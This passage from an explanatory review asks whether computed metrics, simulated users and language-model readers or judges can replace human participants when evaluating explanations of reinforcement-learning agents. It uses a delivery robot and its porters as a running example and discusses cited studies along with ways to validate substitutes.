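Xiong and colleagues left people out because testers differ in skill, studies are expensive, and people may prefer a persuasive explanation to an accurate one. Milani and colleagues had earlier proposed XRL benchmarks that would require human evaluation. The omission matters because all seven methods belong to the same family as saliency maps, which have helped lay people little, so the method that scores best may still be no use to a porter.

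The paper offers some evidence of usefulness from a case study rather than from the scores. Game characters controlled by an agent kept attacking twice before using a special move. TabularSHAP indicated that the agent had treated the move as unavailable, and engineers traced this to a programming error and fixed it. Nobody tested whether they would have found the error as quickly without the explanation.

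### Measuring the effort of reading a policy

To work out the robot's next turn by hand, a porter needs a policy simple enough to follow. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how easy policies are to follow without using human participants. They distilled neural networks into about 40,000 simpler policies, which were linear formulas, two kinds of decision tree and small neural networks.

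They measured the time a computer takes to choose one action, as a proxy for the effort of working out that action by hand, and the program's size in bytes, as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. They first rewrote every policy as plain Python code that performs one operation at a time. Without this step, policies of the same type had almost the same scores however many parameters they had, because optimised software hid the difference.

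Trees and neural networks ranked differently on the two measures. Trees were faster, but some networks were smaller than trees with a similar number of parameters. Trees can be large but fast because each decision uses only one path through the tree. A balanced tree with 127 conditions takes a long time to read in full, but a porter checks only seven of them to predict a turn.

Kohler and colleagues argue that their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models built from equations. Only the time measure agrees with that finding. To support the size measure, they cite Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to grasp than a very deep tree. They could have cited support for either ranking, so the comparison is a weak test of the measures.

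A program that is easy for a computer to run can also be hard for a person to follow. One of the example programs multiplies a car's speed by 30.830, which a computer does almost instantly but a person does slowly. Shortening the name "people_in_lobby" to "x3" would make a program smaller but harder to read. Tambwekar and Gombolay's participants predicted a car's actions better from a tree than from text describing the same policy, and a score for the policy alone can't detect that difference.

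### Models trained to play the user

Researchers can also give a model the same kind of test they would give a participant. For example, they can train one model to predict the agent's action from the state alone, and another to predict it from the state and the explanation. If the first is right for 80 per cent of new states and the second for 88 per cent, the explanation raised the model's accuracy by 8 percentage points.

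Explanations can leak the answer in these tests too, and trained models can exploit patterns that people would miss. If the robot's text generator happened to write "because" before left turns and "since" before right turns, a model could learn to predict every turn from that one word.

Another approach is to build a simulated user around a theory of how people learn. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) describes two. One infers the agent's reward from example actions and predicts which other actions would earn it. The other assumes the agent will do what it did in similar states. The researchers selected examples to suit each simulated user, then tested both users on both selections in a grid world, a small Pac-Man game and a simulation of HIV treatment. With few exceptions, each simulated user predicted the policy best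 from the examples chosen for it.

Then 147 people on Mechanical Turk predicted actions in the grid world or the HIV simulation. They seemed to reason differently in different contexts, and examples that matched their reasoning improved their predictions only in some cases. A developer who chooses clips for a simulated porter therefore has to know how real porters think. A few contrasting clips may be enough if porters infer that the robot avoids crowds, but porters who just remember what it did at each fork need to see every common fork.

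### Language models as readers

Language models can read explanations written for people without special training. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) uses one model to explain a policy's program in plain language and another to rebuild the program from that explanation. The score measures how closely the rebuilt program behaves like the original. A third model rejects explanations that contain programming jargon, because such explanations could simply restate the code.

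Bashir and colleagues tested the score by adding useless lines to programs that play a strategy game, and the scores fell as they added more. This shows that the score can detect clutter, but the study had no human readers. They still regard user studies as the gold standard, and warn that a language model may know more about strategy games than the beginners who are supposed to learn from the program.

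In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) used a language model to evaluate AXIS, which explains the behaviour of simulated self-driving cars. To write an explanation, AXIS has a language model query a driving simulator, for example about what would have happened without another car. A separate language model then rated the explanations and used them to predict the self-driving car's goal and next action in ten traffic scenarios.

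AXIS raised correctness ratings by at least 7.7 per cent over the baselines with all five language models that wrote explanations. It raised the accuracy of goal predictions by 23 per cent with four of them. The explanations therefore seem to contain clues to the car's goal that a language model can use. A passenger might not notice those clues, or might already know the goal from looking out the window.

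### Language models as judges

A judge scores the explanation itself and doesn't have to predict anything from it. *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) benchmarked seven language models that explained single actions in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. Each model received the state, the action and how much each feature had influenced the action.

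Human experts and three language-model judges gave every explanation 0, 1 or 2 points each for soundness and fidelity. Soundness measured whether the explanation correctly described the action's effects and connected them to the agent's goal. Fidelity measured whether it mentioned the features that mattered most according to the list. If the list was wrong, an explanation could score 2 for fidelity by repeating the mistake.

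The researchers compared the judges' majority votes with the experts' scores for 198 explanations of Lunar Lander. The votes matched the experts' scores 76.3 per cent of the time on soundness and 72.2 per cent on fidelity. But the experts gave most explanations 2 points, so a judge that always gave 2 would have matched them 74.7 and 70.7 per cent of the time. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.63 for soundness and 0.61 for fidelity, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judges did better at ranking the models that wrote the explanations. Their rankings had correlations of 0.82 and 0.77 with the experts' rankings.

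The judges were worst at borderline cases. Of the explanations to which the experts gave 1 point, the judges gave the same score to only 1 of 12 for soundness and 3 of 20 for fidelity. They sometimes gave full marks to a fluent explanation that was partly vague, or marked a harmless difference in wording as a mistake. When the researchers added explanations with deliberate errors, the judges gave 0 points for soundness to 76 of 95 unsound explanations, but full marks to 9.

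People therefore checked the judges' scores, but nobody tested whether the explanations helped a reader. An explanation with full marks on both scales could still be too long for a porter, or contain nothing she didn't already know.

### Right answers without the explanation

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examines language models used in place of users in tests of text classifiers. The language model receives explanations of a classifier's decisions, then predicts how the classifier will label new texts.

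The researchers used equal numbers of texts that the classifier had labelled correctly and incorrectly, so always giving the true label would score 0.5. On several datasets, the language models scored above 0.7 when given only the task description and the category names, without an explanation or any of the classifier's decisions. Even a model that predicted the classifier's label for every correctly labelled text would have to predict 40 per cent of its mistakes to reach 0.7. The language models could presumably do this because they tend to misclassify the same texts.

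Adding explanations changed few predictions, even when the explanations differed greatly in quality. For a classifier that sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method listed words such as "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against "dentist", and another listed "Dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence for it. Both methods had an average score of 0.712.

Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 1" forces the language model to learn their meaning from the explanations, but it can also reward explanations that only name the category. Poché and colleagues tested a fake method that did just that, for example by explaining Class 1 as "surgeon". It beat all the real explanation methods it was compared with, although it revealed nothing about how the classifier worked.

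A simple ranking of methods would not reveal either shortcut. Poché and colleagues recommend a baseline that leaks the labels, more test cases in which the classifier is wrong, several language models with separate results for each, and new or difficult tasks. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step, so stronger models might make better use of explanations, but they might also guess better without them.

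### People and language models on the same test

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave people and language models similar tests. Twenty-eight volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a changed version of the question. They did this first without seeing GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, and then with it.

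Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, which is 14 more correct answers out of 700 and could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some people changed a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail.

The language models seemed to benefit far more than people did. Across the full set of tests, which also covered explanations from two other models, accuracy rose by about 30 points for a weaker language model and 15 for a stronger one. Part of this difference may come from the scoring. People always had to guess, but the language models could apparently decline, so explanations may have raised the language models' scores just by making them answer more often.

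The language model matched people's answers to the same questions only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. A researcher with only the language-model results would have concluded that the explanations worked well and would have missed the increase in people's confidence.

Poché's team studied classifiers, and Hong and Roth studied a language model that answers questions, so their results apply to reinforcement learning policies only by analogy. The analogy is closest when an agent does what common sense suggests. A language model could guess, without the reward bars, that a delivery robot will avoid a crowded lobby, but it would probably be wrong about the empty lobby on Sunday. Some direct evidence about policies comes from a study by Lu and colleagues, cited by Belouadah and colleagues, in which language models struggled to work out an agent's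 behaviour from records of its actions.

### What would validate a substitute?

A substitute should rank explanation methods in the same order as the intended users' performance does. To test this, the robot's developers could have porters use each of several displays to decide when to override the robot, then run the substitute on the same displays. These should include one with no explanation, one with a placebo explanation and one that leaks the answer, since a substitute that ranks any of them too highly has a serious fault.

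The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's correlation:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of displays and d_i is the difference between the two ranks of display i. Suppose the substitute ranks five displays in the same order as the porters' results but swaps the best two. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Despite this high correlation, developers who relied on the substitute would install the wrong display. They should therefore also report how often the substitute picks the best display and how much performance would be lost when it picks another.

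When a study compares only a few explanation methods, a substitute for participants can match the ranking from their results by luck. Towers and colleagues compared four methods in Ms. Pac-Man, so a random ranking would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly. Their data would still allow a quick first test of a substitute. But a language model's training data may have included descriptions of the experiment, so a good result would need confirmation on unpublished tasks.

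New tasks are also necessary because researchers can adjust a prompt or a score until it fits the results they already have. If a substitute works for one robot in one building, researchers should test it on another robot before anyone relies on it. They should also test it again when the underlying language model or the users change, since a model that matches students may not match head porters.

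The choice of human test also matters. A simulated user that perfectly reproduced the prediction scores in the study by Buçinca and colleagues would still not have shown the difference in people's decisions.

### Where substitutes already help

Computed scores can rule out some explanations without testing them on participants, such as reward bars that don't add up to the robot's values. Computing time can also rule out an explanation. In XRL-Bench's basketball game, some methods took around ten seconds per explanation, which is too slow for a visitor who has two seconds to step aside.

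Developers can also use a language model to find and replace flawed questions before people take the test. If the model predicts most of the robot's turns without an explanation, many of the questions may be too easy to guess. If it predicts them from the explanation alone, the explanation probably gives away the answers.

Language-model judges can reduce how much generated text people have to check. Suppose 50 of the robot's 1,000 messages are wrong, and the judges make errors at the same rates as they did in Lunar Lander before the researchers added faulty explanations. They would flag about 190 messages, most of them correct. Engineers could check those by hand, but about 9 wrong messages would remain among the ones the judges didn't flag.

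Screening can also make a user study affordable. With six candidate displays and 175 people per group, dropping the three least promising displays would reduce the number of participants needed by 525. But the substitute could reject the display that would have helped porters most. The developers could limit this risk by keeping one rejected display, chosen at random, in the user study. If porters do better with it than with the displays that passed, the developers should stop using that substitute for screening.
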